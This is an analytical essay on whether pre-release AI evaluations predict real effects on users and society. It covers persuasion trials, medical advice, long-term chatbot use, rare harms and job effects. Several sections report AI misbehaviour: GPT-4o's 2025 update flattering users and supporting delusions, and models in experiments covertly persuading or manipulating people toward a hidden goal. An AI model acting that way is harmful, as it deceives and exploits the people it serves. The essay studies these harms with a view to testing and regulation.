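The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from how much it can write. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited its messages to human length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were false. A test that graded a model's arguments for accuracy or elegance could therefore miss much of what makes the model persuasive.

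Even a test of people's opinions may not predict what they do. Earlier research found that a model's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be unrelated, so the fourth experiment measured donations. Participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by about 21p and the canvassers by about 7p.

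When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect on opinion was no longer detectable, and neither the AI nor the human persuaders still had a detectable effect on donations. The participants were also paid volunteers who typically spent 14 minutes on a political conversation, and a campaign might struggle to get voters to do the same. The immediate result is strong evidence that current models can persuade people, but it is a poor estimate of how many votes a campaign could change, even before considering repeated or covert influence.

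### Errors in both directions

Capability scores clearly overstated the benefit in the Oxford trial. They may also have overstated the danger in biology, since models that beat experts on written tests gave novices at most a modest advantage in the laboratory. The biology conclusion is less certain because the laboratory trial was too small to rule out a meaningful effect.

Test scores can also understate a model's ability. Hua and colleagues cite an evaluation of ChatGPT Health that found the product rated more than half of emergencies as less urgent than they were. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the test's format caused some of the errors. The study tested five frontier models on 17 scenarios, first in the original format and then as messages like those a patient might write. The models were 6.4 points more accurate with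 the patient-style messages. Forcing them to choose A, B, C or D had caused some of the failures. The study shows that a test's format can hide a model's ability, but it doesn't show how well patients would do, because no real patients took part.

People can also add something that a model lacks. On one difficult exam in Zhang and colleagues' study, novices with models scored 28%, while the best model alone scored 21%. People may therefore be able to do something dangerous with a model that scores low on its own. Evaluators might still use these scores to decide which risks to study first in tests with people, as long as they don't treat a low score as proof of safety.

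Some effects of using a model don't appear in its test score. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) asked 46 doctors to make 736 pairs of decisions about skin conditions, without telling them in advance that some of the model's answers or citations were wrong. The model made the doctors more accurate but also led some to rely on it when they shouldn't have. An accuracy score can't show how often a model's mistakes change the mind of a doctor who would have been right alone.

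### Newer models

Newer models have probably narrowed the gap for programmers, though METR's data can't show by how much. In medicine the evidence is mixed, and no published trial appears to have repeated the Oxford experiment with 2026 models. In one encouraging result from the patient-style messages, the five models recognised the urgency of diabetic ketoacidosis (the emergency in the vomiting example) in every trial.

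Hua and colleagues found that newer models still often give advice before they have the facts. In July 2026 they tested three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four written cases. In 9 of 12 conversations, the model recommended home treatment in its first reply, before the patient had answered any questions. A short instruction to ask questions first reduced this to zero. Even then, in the case of a vomiting patient, only one of the three models immediately asked about long-term illness or medication. The test was small and used scripted and simulated patients, but it suggests that developers could recover some of the lost information without making their models more knowledgeable.

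For biology, the largest laboratory trial is already out of date. OpenAI released GPT-5 while the trial was under way, and the results came out six months after it ended. Developers can get capability test results before release, but a trial this long may cover models they have already replaced. Requiring one for every release would be impractical, but regulators could require a new trial when capability scores rise sharply or a product starts doing work that users previously had to do themselves.

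## Can harms from long use be found before release?

Trials of persuasion and medical advice usually measure effects after a single session, but some harms may take weeks or months to develop. A person might slowly come to depend on a chatbot for company, or change their politics after many small nudges. If developers could find such harms before release, requiring tests with people would reveal much more than requiring tests of the model alone. The evidence suggests that they could find many of the common ones, often with cheaper tests than a long trial. Rare harms are much harder to find, because a trial needs a very large number of people to be likely to include even one case.

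### OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The updated model was sycophantic: it tried to please people even when this was bad for them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat (2025) reported that it praised almost any idea and even supported delusions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday 27 April the company had noticed a problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

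The update did well in most of OpenAI's checks. Automated tests of its abilities and behaviour generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users, which doesn't include flattery. OpenAI then ran a small A/B test, giving some users the new version and comparing their reactions with other users'. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and how much people used the product. Users who tried the new version seemed to like it.

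The only warning came from staff who test each model by talking to it. Some of them said the updated model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style and didn't identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It had to choose between its testers' impressions and the good results from users, and it released the update.

The A/B test was badly suited to detecting sycophancy. OpenAI had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new signal in training, and it believes this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The company then judged the updated model partly by the same kind of rating. People can enjoy flattery for a long time, so running the same test for three months might only have produced more good ratings.

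But people didn't need months to notice the problem once the model was public. A tester could probably have found it in an afternoon by giving the model a hundred terrible business plans and counting how many it praised. The case is therefore weak evidence for long trials and much better evidence for measuring something other than satisfaction.

OpenAI afterwards added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was only a proxy measure or a tester's judgement and the A/B results looked good. It also planned an "alpha" stage for some releases, in which volunteers would try a model early and give feedback. No frontier AI law then in force required any of this.

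### Emotional reliance as a standard test

In October 2025 OpenAI added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for its future models. The company uses the term for signs that someone is becoming attached to the model at the expense of their relationships, wellbeing or obligations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week 0.15% of users show possible signs of heightened attachment and 0.07% of psychosis or mania. Among 500 million weekly users, 0.15% would be 750,000 people.

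In the new test, OpenAI uses an AI model to check whether ChatGPT's replies in deliberately difficult conversations break the company's rules on unhealthy attachment. OpenAI reported in an addendum to the model's safety documentation that the August 2025 version of GPT-5 scored 0.507 and the October version 0.976, where 1 would mean that every reply was acceptable. The scores show a large improvement in the model's replies, but they don't show that users became less attached. The standard is also uncertain, since clinicians who rated replies on mental health, suicide and reliance agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

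A developer can repeat a test like this before every release, and can test long conversations without waiting for people to have them. OpenAI built a set of long conversations about self-harm and suicide, chosen because models were likely to fail on them, and reports that its newer models were reliable in more than 95% of cases. In a later statement, though, OpenAI called recognising risks that emerge only over time "a difficult, long-term challenge".

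All these tests assume that the company knows which replies lead to dependence. Checking that assumption requires following people over time.

### Four weeks with a chatbot

The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran one of the few randomised trials that looked for harms from long use, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned them to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to talk about personal subjects, impersonal subjects or whatever they liked.

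By the end of the trial, people who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier, depended on it more and socialised less, even after the researchers adjusted for participants' starting scores. But participants chose how long to talk, so someone going through a bad month might have used the chatbot more because they were already becoming lonelier.

The randomised comparisons are better evidence of cause, and the differences they found were small. With equal time spent, people using either voice scored 0.03 to 0.04 points lower for loneliness than people using text, on a scale from 1 to 4. Personal conversations slightly raised loneliness but lowered dependence. These results would have been hard to guess. Dependence was higher with text, and the text conversations were also more emotional, though a developer might reasonably have expected the expressive voice to create the strongest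 attachment.

Every participant used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether chatbots make people lonelier than they would otherwise be. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, which Fang and colleagues say could be due to holidays or the time of year.

The trial may also have included too few heavy users, the people who matter most. Its thousand paid volunteers averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged about 28, so it was a poor way to study people who talk to a chatbot all evening. A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), combined the trial with an analysis of ordinary ChatGPT use. Most users in both treated the chatbot fairly neutrally or as a tool, while a small group of heavy users often had emotional conversations.

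Surveys can reach more of these people but are worse at establishing cause. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22. A third said they had an AI companion, and those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. This correlation may exist because lonely young people are more likely to look for an AI friend.

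Shorter trials can still reveal some effects of repeated use. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues had 992 people discuss relationship problems with a model for 15 to 20 minutes on five consecutive days. Some used a model with access to their earlier conversations or a profile of them, and others used one with neither. Repeated use affected how close people felt to the model, and how competent and useful they found it, more than personalisation did. A developer that tested only first conversations would have missed those changes.

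The two-day pilot, which had 119 participants, produced the most useful result for release testing. While reading the conversations to check that the system worked, the researchers noticed that the model sometimes escalated the emotion, so they rewrote its instructions. Reading the transcripts of a small trial was enough to find a fault that resembles part of what went wrong with GPT-4o.

### One manipulative conversation and eight weeks of nudges

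*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) reports nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Two groups discussed public policy, investments or health supplements with the model, which had a hidden goal, such as steering them towards a risky fund. The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt, with only one of these groups. A control group read cards that favoured one side.

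In the policy experiments, the model used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies when told to and 8.8% when not. Yet it was often about equally successful at changing what people believed or did in both cases, and appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less success. A developer therefore can't measure harm just by counting manipulative sentences. The results also varied by subject, with the strongest effects in finance and the weakest in health, and participants in India usually responded differently from those in the other two countries. Google DeepMind had already published some of the results with Gemini 3 Pro's release documents, which suggests that a large developer can fit such experiments into its normal process.

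Each participant had only one conversation, so these experiments can't show whether influence accumulates. A familiar chatbot that argued its case every week might be more persuasive than a stranger in a survey. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this directly. They built their own chatbot and had people use it for four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to one of three groups for eight more weeks:

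- The first group's chatbot covertly argued against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally.
- The second group used an ordinary chatbot.
- The third group also used an ordinary chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, an effect barely distinguishable from zero, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. If participants had been voting on a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert argument would have shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21.

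The covert chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in only 3.4% of conversations, and after five weeks two thirds of the group had never seen a mention. The researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page, but 40% still never saw one. Extra exposure didn't seem to make people much more persuaded either. Those whose earlier conversations offered the most chances to raise the subject received more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. The mentions were short, with a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

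Velez and colleagues told the chatbot to be restrained and changed only its instructions, so a company that trained a model to persuade might have a larger effect. Participants also knew they might see persuasive material. But the researchers chose a topic on which few Americans have firm views, and an election might be harder to influence. Even with these mild instructions, people in the covert group rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

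OpenAI's short test with users made GPT-4o look good even though it was harmful, whereas a short persuasion trial would have greatly exaggerated this chatbot's effect in ordinary use. To estimate a long-term effect, a tester needs to know both how often people encounter the harmful behaviour and how strong it is.

### Harms too rare for a trial

Loneliness and political opinion vary across everyone in a trial, so a thousand people can provide useful evidence about them. A mental health crisis is different because most participants will never have one. Suppose that a model causes a serious harm to 1 user in 10,000 each week, and that its developer tests it on 1,000 people for four weeks. That gives 4,000 person-weeks of use, and the expected number of cases is:

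4,000 × 1/10,000 = 0.4

The chance of seeing no cases at all is:

(1 − 1/10,000)^4,000 ≈ 0.67, or 67%

About two times in three, the developer would see nothing wrong. If a billion people then used the model every week, the same rate of one case per 10,000 users would produce 100,000 cases a week.

This calculation assumes independence, meaning that every week of use carries the same risk whoever the user is and whatever happened to them before, which may not be true of real harms. If the harm affected the same vulnerable people every week, the trial would find it only if it recruited one of them, and the chance of seeing nothing would rise to about 90%. If the harm appeared only after six months of use, a four-week trial could not find it.

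If cases occur independently, the developer would need about 7,500 people for a 95% chance of seeing at least one in four weeks. One case would be weak evidence that the model caused harm, because people also have crises without using a chatbot. Suppose the weekly rate is 1 in 10,000 without the model and 2 in 10,000 with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance, the developer would need roughly 59,000 people in each group. Velez and colleagues sent 4.97 million email invitations to enrol 4,423 people. At that enrolment rate, recruiting 118,000 people would take more than 130 million invitations.

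Many harms are more common than the one in the example. OpenAI's figure for heightened attachment is fifteen times as high, so a trial of 1,000 people would probably include someone who showed signs of it. The developer would still need a comparison group to find out whether the model had caused those signs.

### Simulated users, trials and staged release

A developer has four main ways to look for harms from long use, and the table compares what each requires. The pay figures are calculated from the rates the researchers reported and leave out staff, software and recruitment fees.

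| Method | Time | Cost | Ethical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users | Hours or days | Mostly computing | Few, because no person is at risk |
| Short trial | Days or a few weeks | About $56,000 in pay for Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues' five-day trial | Researchers must not cause real harm, and must explain any deception afterwards |
| Long trial | Several months | Up to $177,000 in pay for the eight weeks of Velez and colleagues' trial, plus building a chatbot | Researchers must watch for people in distress and step in |
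| Staged release | Weeks or months | Little for recruitment, more for monitoring and delay | Users face real harm and may not know they are part of a test |

**Simulated users** could let a developer run thousands of month-long friendships overnight to check how a model behaves late in a long conversation. But a simulated user can't become lonely, and the model may behave differently with one than with a real person. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues found that the model they tested used manipulative tactics more often with simulated people than with real ones. Simulations are therefore better for finding replies that deserve investigation than for estimating how many people those replies would hurt.

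Of the four options, **short trials** seem the most useful for the effort. They can detect changes in trust or closeness, and they give staff real conversations to read. The smaller the effect that matters, the more people a trial needs. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues planned for 380 people in each of three groups, to have at least a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. Such a trial would be far too small to detect an effect the size of the one Velez and colleagues measured for covert persuasion.

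The ethical limit on these studies matters more than their cost. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues say it isn't defensible to cause real harm in an experiment, so they invented the supplements, investment funds and charities, and told participants the truth at the end. Researchers studying dependence would also have to intervene before anyone became seriously dependent, so they could measure early signs of harm but would have to infer more serious harm from them.

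Long trials can measure average effects that develop slowly, but they can take longer than the time between model updates. Participants in a trial by Velez and colleagues used a chatbot for twelve weeks, while OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year before May 2025, or about one every ten weeks. A law would therefore have to require such trials only for changes that could alter people's relationship with the product, such as a new voice.

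**Staged release** is the only one of these methods that can easily reach enough people to find rare harms. The developer gives the model to a small share of users, watches what happens and then expands access. One per cent of 500 million users is 5 million people. If a harm affects 1 in 10,000 of them each week, there would be 500 cases in the first week.

Those 500 cases would be hard to pick out. Suppose an automated detector catches 99% of real cases and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would find 495 of the 500, but it would also flag about 50,000 people who were fine. OpenAI describes the same difficulty and compares it to screening for a rare disease. Reviewers would have to read many private conversations to tell which cases were real, and the developer would still have to check whether the rate was higher than in the old version.

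Staged release also tests the product on people who may not have agreed to it. Asking for volunteers, as OpenAI planned for its alpha stage, deals with consent but attracts enthusiasts, who may be less vulnerable or more forgiving than other users. A law could reduce the risk by requiring the developer to set criteria in advance for stopping the expansion, including some that don't depend on how much people like the model. If OpenAI had given its April update to 1% of users over that first weekend and looked for sycophancy, it might have found the problem without exposing the other 99%. Staged release would still miss a harm that takes a year to develop unless the first stage lasted a year, so a duty to test before release can't replace monitoring afterwards.

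## Can effects on society be measured and traced to one model?

Trials and staged releases cover the people who use a model, but effects on society also reach people who don't, such as a graduate who can't find work because employers now give junior tasks to a chatbot. Studying these effects means detecting a change, showing that AI caused it, and working out which company's model was involved. For jobs, economists have made good progress on the first step, much less on the second and almost none on the third. A developer legally required to measure its own model's effect on employment would have to do all three.

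### Young workers in the US, France and Canada

The most detailed US evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) sorted occupations into five groups by how far language models could do their tasks, and tracked employment from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others. Older workers showed no comparable gap, and the paper found no sign of widespread job losses. Employers were hiring fewer young people for exposed jobs but weren't dismissing more of them.

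In October 2026 the Banque de France published a similar finding about hiring. *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in occupations where generative AI could most easily do or assist the work. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* gives the fall as 75,000 permanent contracts a year. But fewer contracts also ended, and total employment at companies that used AI heavily did not differ significantly from employment elsewhere.

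Statistics Canada found no such pattern. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026) reports that employment among younger workers grew by about 5% between November 2022 and December 2025, with no significant difference between jobs more and less exposed to AI. A later Statistics Canada study also found little evidence that AI caused weak youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*.

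| Study | Data | Ages | Comparison | Result for young workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Payroll records of 3.5 to 5 million US workers a month | 22–25 | Two most exposed fifths of occupations against the other three | Employment 19% lower than if it had kept pace |
| Bergeaud and colleagues | Hires and contract endings in France | 21–29 | More and less exposed occupations | Larger fall in permanent hires in exposed occupations |
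| Mehdi and Frenette | Monthly survey of Canadian workers | 15–29 | Three groups, by exposure and by whether AI is likely to assist or replace workers | No significant difference in employment growth |

Some of the disagreement arises because the French result concerns hires, while the US and Canadian results concern the number of people in work. Suppose a company with 100 employees usually hires 15 people a year and loses 15. If it now hires 10 and loses 10, it still has 100 employees, but it has hired a third fewer people. The Bank of Canada found something similar in job searches. Compared with 2019, unemployed people were finding it harder to get work in highly exposed occupations, while the rate at which workers lost or left jobs had stayed about the same in more and less exposed ones.

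The age groups also differ. The Centre for the Study of Living Standards' *Weak Hiring, Not Layoffs, Behind Canada's Youth Unemployment Surge* (2026) found that weakness in Canada's youth job market was concentrated among teenagers, whom the US study's main results leave out. Teenagers' trouble finding summer jobs is weak evidence of whether AI is replacing junior accountants. The Canadian study also put shop salespeople and software engineers in the same high-exposure group, which could hide a fall in one of them.

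Even within one country, estimates depend on the data source. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young US workers was 13.2 percentage points in ADP's records but 2.2 points in a large government survey. The survey estimate's plausible range runs from a 5.5-point fall to a 1.1-point rise. ADP's sample has too many large companies and exposed occupations to represent the whole economy. The two sources match closely for professional, information and financial services, and differ most for education, health and public administration. Part of the difference may come from changes in how the Census Bureau weighted its 2024 survey.

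The Nordic results are also mixed. In Sweden, Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026) reports that young people are finding it harder to get jobs in AI-related fields, even as more older people are in work. Norway had Europe's highest rate of generative AI use at work in 2025, at 35% of workers, but Norwegian SciTech News' *AI is not displacing young job seekers yet* (2026) reports that researchers using three methods found no evidence that young workers were especially vulnerable. Hiring of young people into exposed office jobs has probably weakened in several countries, but estimates of how much vary widely.

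### A difference-in-differences example

Most of this research relies on a version of a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose that employment in exposed jobs falls from 100 to 85 after AI arrives, while employment in other jobs falls from 100 to 95. Some of the fall in exposed jobs may just reflect a weak economy, so economists subtract the change in the other jobs:

(85 − 100) − (95 − 100) = −15 − (−5) = −10

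The estimate is that AI reduced employment in exposed jobs by 10. This is a causal effect only if several assumptions hold:

- Without AI, exposed jobs would also have fallen by 5.
- Nothing else hit exposed jobs harder than other jobs over the same period.
- AI didn't change employment in the comparison jobs.
- The researchers sorted jobs into the right groups and counted them in the same way throughout.

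The third assumption can fail without changing the employment figures. Suppose both groups would have fallen to 92 without AI. AI then eliminates 7 exposed jobs, and 3 of the people who would have held them find work in the other group. Employment still ends at 85 and 95, so the estimate is still a fall of 10. But AI reduced employment by only 7 in exposed occupations and by only 4 overall.

The ADP data raise doubts about the first assumption. Among young workers, the most exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed ones between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, then lost about 30. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute 13 of those 30 points to the end of the pandemic boom. The other 17 are harder to explain that way, because the decline continued for more than three years after the 13-point gain had disappeared.

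Remote work is the main challenge to the second assumption. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) notes that jobs people can do from home also tend to be easier to automate, so a study can mistake the effect of remote work for the effect of AI, or the reverse. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler examined 243 million hires in four English-speaking countries. According to HCAMag's *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs*, they found that the apparent effect of AI largely disappeared once they accounted for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed the same method as closely as they could with ADP's data and still found that exposure to AI predicted a decline in the junior share of hires.

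Their own estimates depend more on the adjustment for education. They found an 18-point fall for young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to those in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for interest rates hardly changed this figure, adjusting for remote work reduced it to 15 points, and adjusting for how many workers in each occupation had degrees reduced it to 9. The pandemic may have left recent graduates less well prepared, in which case the smaller figure is closer to AI's effect. But language models are good at much of what people learn in formal education, so adjusting for degrees could also remove part of the effect the researchers want to measure.

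The timing is uncertain too. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) found that, after accounting for company-wide changes, the decline became notable only in 2024. That arguably fits AI better than a decline starting in late 2022 would, since employers needed time to adopt it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still describe their findings as early indicators and don't claim to have measured a causal effect. DG Trésor, the French Treasury, considers AI's total effect on employment impossible to determine from the studies so far.

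### From AI in general to one developer

Even if the assumptions hold and AI did reduce employment in exposed jobs by 10, the calculation does not identify a developer. The exposure scores measure how well language models in general could do a job's tasks, and the employment figures count everyone in that job, whichever model their employer uses.

Market shares don't measure how many job losses each developer's model caused. Suppose developer A supplies half of the AI used in these jobs, B supplies 30% and C supplies 20%. Dividing the ten lost jobs by market share would assign them 5, 3 and 2. But if A's model had never existed, most of its customers would have bought from B or C, and employment might have fallen to 85.5 instead of 85. A's model would then have made a difference of half a job. If B's and C's models made differences of 0.3 and 0.2 of a job, the three developers together would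 account for only one of the ten losses. The other nine wouldn't be assigned to any developer, because each developer's customers could have bought a similar product from another.

Researchers also lack the records needed to compare developers. ADP removes companies' identities from its data, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues couldn't find out which employers had adopted AI or whose models they had bought. Knowing this would help, but companies choose whether to adopt AI and which product to use, so differences in their hiring may have other causes. For example, a company might buy an AI agent because it was already planning to cut junior staff.

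Tracing an effect to one product is easier when access to it changes and people have few substitutes. The Stack Overflow study that Weidinger and colleagues cite used differences in access to a single system. Such comparisons are harder now that an employer who loses access to one model can switch to another. A sudden change in one model's behaviour, such as GPT-4o's turn to flattery in April 2025, is also easier to study than a gradual improvement across the industry.

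### The growing sameness of writing and ideas

Evidence that AI makes people's work more alike comes mainly from experiments, which can establish cause more easily than employment data can. In a 2024 study in *Science Advances*, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked people to write very short stories, some with ideas from GPT-4 and some without. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative on average, but those stories were more similar to one another.

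An experiment can also compare models. Vishakh Padmakumar and He He had people write argumentative essays alone, with GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a version trained on human feedback. The essays written with InstructGPT were more alike than those written alone, while those written with GPT-3 showed no significant loss of diversity. The researchers could link the effect to a particular model because they had decided who used which one. Outside the laboratory, people combine several models with their own editing and copy from each other, which makes an effect harder to trace to one model.

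A small change in each person's behaviour can matter a great deal in total. Suppose 1,000 researchers are working on a problem, and each has a 1% chance of trying an unusual approach that turns out to work. The chance that nobody tries it is:

0.99^1,000 ≈ 0.00004, or 0.004%

Now suppose a popular assistant steers people towards standard approaches, so that each researcher's chance falls to 0.1%. The chance that nobody tries the unusual approach becomes:

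0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.37, or 37%

Each researcher's probability has changed by less than one percentage point, which would be hard to detect in an ordinary user study. The calculation assumes that researchers choose independently. If they all followed the same suggestion, the group could lose the approach even more easily.

A developer could test for part of this before release by asking its model the same open question a thousand times and measuring how varied the answers are. It could also compare them with answers from rival models, since switching models would add little variety if they all suggested the same things. These would be capability tests, and they couldn't measure how much variety a school or a scientific field had lost, which would depend on how many people used the model and how closely they followed it.

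### Developers' published usage studies

Developers can see what people do with their models, which employment records don't show. Anthropic's Economic Index estimates how often requests to Claude concern different work tasks, and separates requests that hand over a task from those in which the person works on it with the model. Using this index, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment had fallen most in occupations where people used Claude to automate tasks, with no similar decline where people mostly used it to help with their work. This is some of the best evidence that AI contributed to the fall in hiring, because remote work and interest rates don't obviously explain the difference.

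The index covers one company's users, so an office that mainly used Microsoft's Copilot would barely affect it. The March 2025 release included only Claude's consumer app, while later ones also covered requests that other companies' software sent to the model. The index omits tasks with too few requests, and Claude itself sorts the requests by task, so its mistakes enter the results. Even correct sorting reveals little about jobs, because a manager who asks for a draft letter may have decided not to hire an assistant, or may be doing the work while the assistant is on holiday.

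Outsiders can check some of this. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried five other measures of exposure, including one based on conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot, and each showed young people's employment falling by 10% to 13% in the most exposed jobs. These results support the general finding about exposed jobs but don't confirm Anthropic's division between automation and assistance. To check that division, an independent researcher would need access to a sample of conversations or permission to run another classifier on them. Automated summaries protect users' privacy, but outsiders can't use them to recheck the original labels.

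Anthropic has also studied employment. IO+'s *AI's real labor impact* reports that the company's 2026 study found no systematic rise in unemployment among workers exposed to AI, but a possible slowdown in hiring at ages 22 to 25. This suggests that developers sometimes publish results that reflect badly on their industry. The study also found that jobs with more AI use tend to have slower projected growth. IO+ concludes from this that AI is "actively suppressing" future employment, but a correlation with a forecast can't show that.

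Public surveys can cover the use of every developer's models at once. Genre and Parpais report that the Banque de France questioned about 7,000 companies in early 2026. Two thirds of those with at least 20 employees used generative AI, mainly in support functions. Managers may not know everything their staff do with chatbots, but the central bank can choose the questions and does not sell AI models.

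### Duties that don't require tracing harm to one developer

If a law applied only after someone had proved that a particular model caused a social harm, it would rarely apply to job losses. Legislators could avoid this problem by making developers share responsibility for research, charging them to fund public research, or requiring them to supply data. EU law already makes large online platforms assess their risks to society without such proof.

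**Shared industry duties.** A law could require all large developers to commission a yearly study of AI's effects on employment. No developer could refuse by blaming its rivals' models, and the study would cover customers who switched between products. But the companies would share an interest in choosing cautious researchers and narrow questions, and each could blame the others if the study was poor. The regulator could keep the companies from steering the study by choosing the researchers itself, but they would then contribute mainly money. A finding that AI had reduced junior hiring by 10% also wouldn't show any one company what to change.

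**Public research funded by a levy.** The government could collect that money directly through a levy on each company's AI revenue, without anyone having to prove harm. A levy of 0.01% on combined revenue of $100 billion would raise $10 million a year. A public body could use it to pay for research that no company wants to fund, including experiments on whether AI makes students' essays more alike.

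For jobs, the money might be best spent on improving official statistics. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the ideal data would cover all employment, be collected frequently, and include each worker's age and occupation. Such data would show whether young people missing from ADP's companies had found work elsewhere, perhaps at small new businesses, but not which employers used AI. A levy on revenue would also raise little from developers that give their models away, even if many people used them.

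**Duties to supply data.** The usage reports that Stein and colleagues propose could also show how much each business customer uses a model, for which kinds of task, and whether mainly to automate work or assist with it. A national statistics office could then link these figures to employment records. Officials could require the data without first proving that the model had done harm, and the developer wouldn't need to estimate the model's effect on society.

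This would fill the largest gap in the job studies. Economists could compare similar companies before and after they started using AI, although they would still have to account for why some adopted it earlier. They might also find differences between products. If A's customers cut junior hiring by 12% and B's similar customers cut it by 2%, the regulator would have good reason to examine what A was selling, but not to penalize A, because the difference could still reflect the kinds of companies that chose A.

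Usage counts would be much less helpful for studying whether AI makes people's writing more alike, because a million requests for help with essays could produce varied work or nearly identical work. Researchers would need samples of the writing, preferably including some by people who hadn't used AI. Schools and publishers would often be better sources of these samples than developers.

Data duties combined with a levy seem the most practical of these options. They would give independent researchers money and information, and a single developer could comply without solving a problem that economists haven't solved. Governments can often respond to a social effect without knowing whose model contributed to it. For example, if AI were reducing junior hiring, a government could subsidise apprenticeships in the affected occupations.

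## Should frontier AI law or other law carry these duties?

Legislators could require studies of users and society without changing frontier AI law. California and China already regulate companion chatbots, and the EU regulates large online services and high-risk uses of AI. As of late 2026, these laws only partly support the argument that frontier laws can stay narrow because other laws deal with the harms they leave out. Some have hardly begun to apply, and several require companies to protect people without requiring them to measure whether the protections work.

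### Companion chatbots in the United States

California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that form emotional bonds with users and exempts commercial and technical bots, according to the National Law Review. Its duties apply to anyone who makes such a chatbot available, as the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims points out, so a company can't avoid them by building its product on another developer's model.

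From 1 July 2027, operators must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish the data. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, they must report how many times they referred users to a crisis service, how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts, and how they stop their chatbots from producing responses about suicide.

The number of referrals will be hard to interpret. If an operator reports 5,000 referrals one year and 10,000 the next, it may have twice as many users, it may have become better at detecting distress, or its chatbot may be making people worse. The information operators must report wouldn't show which explanation is right, or what happened to anyone after a referral. Operators must use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts, but the Daily Journal notes that the law gives no guidance on which methods are suitable. An earlier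 version of the bill required regular independent audits, according to an analysis published by the California Legislature.

The law has produced little evidence so far because no operator has to file a report until 2027. In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed over a dozen bills on children's online safety, and Law360's *Calif. Enacts Laws To Curb Addictive Feeds, AI Risks For Kids* reports that the package requires AI companies to adopt guardrails against teenage suicide and self-harm. The reach of such laws depends heavily on how they define the products they cover. McQue (2026), in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, reports that technology companies are trying to write state chatbot rules that exempt some of their main products.

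State officials have also used older consumer laws. On 14 October 2026, eight attorneys general filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI that share large identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) reports that the states allege OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe while speeding up its safety testing. These cases could reveal internal test results, but only for products that have already led to a lawsuit. Companies may also respond by making fewer claims about safety, which is easier than doing more research.

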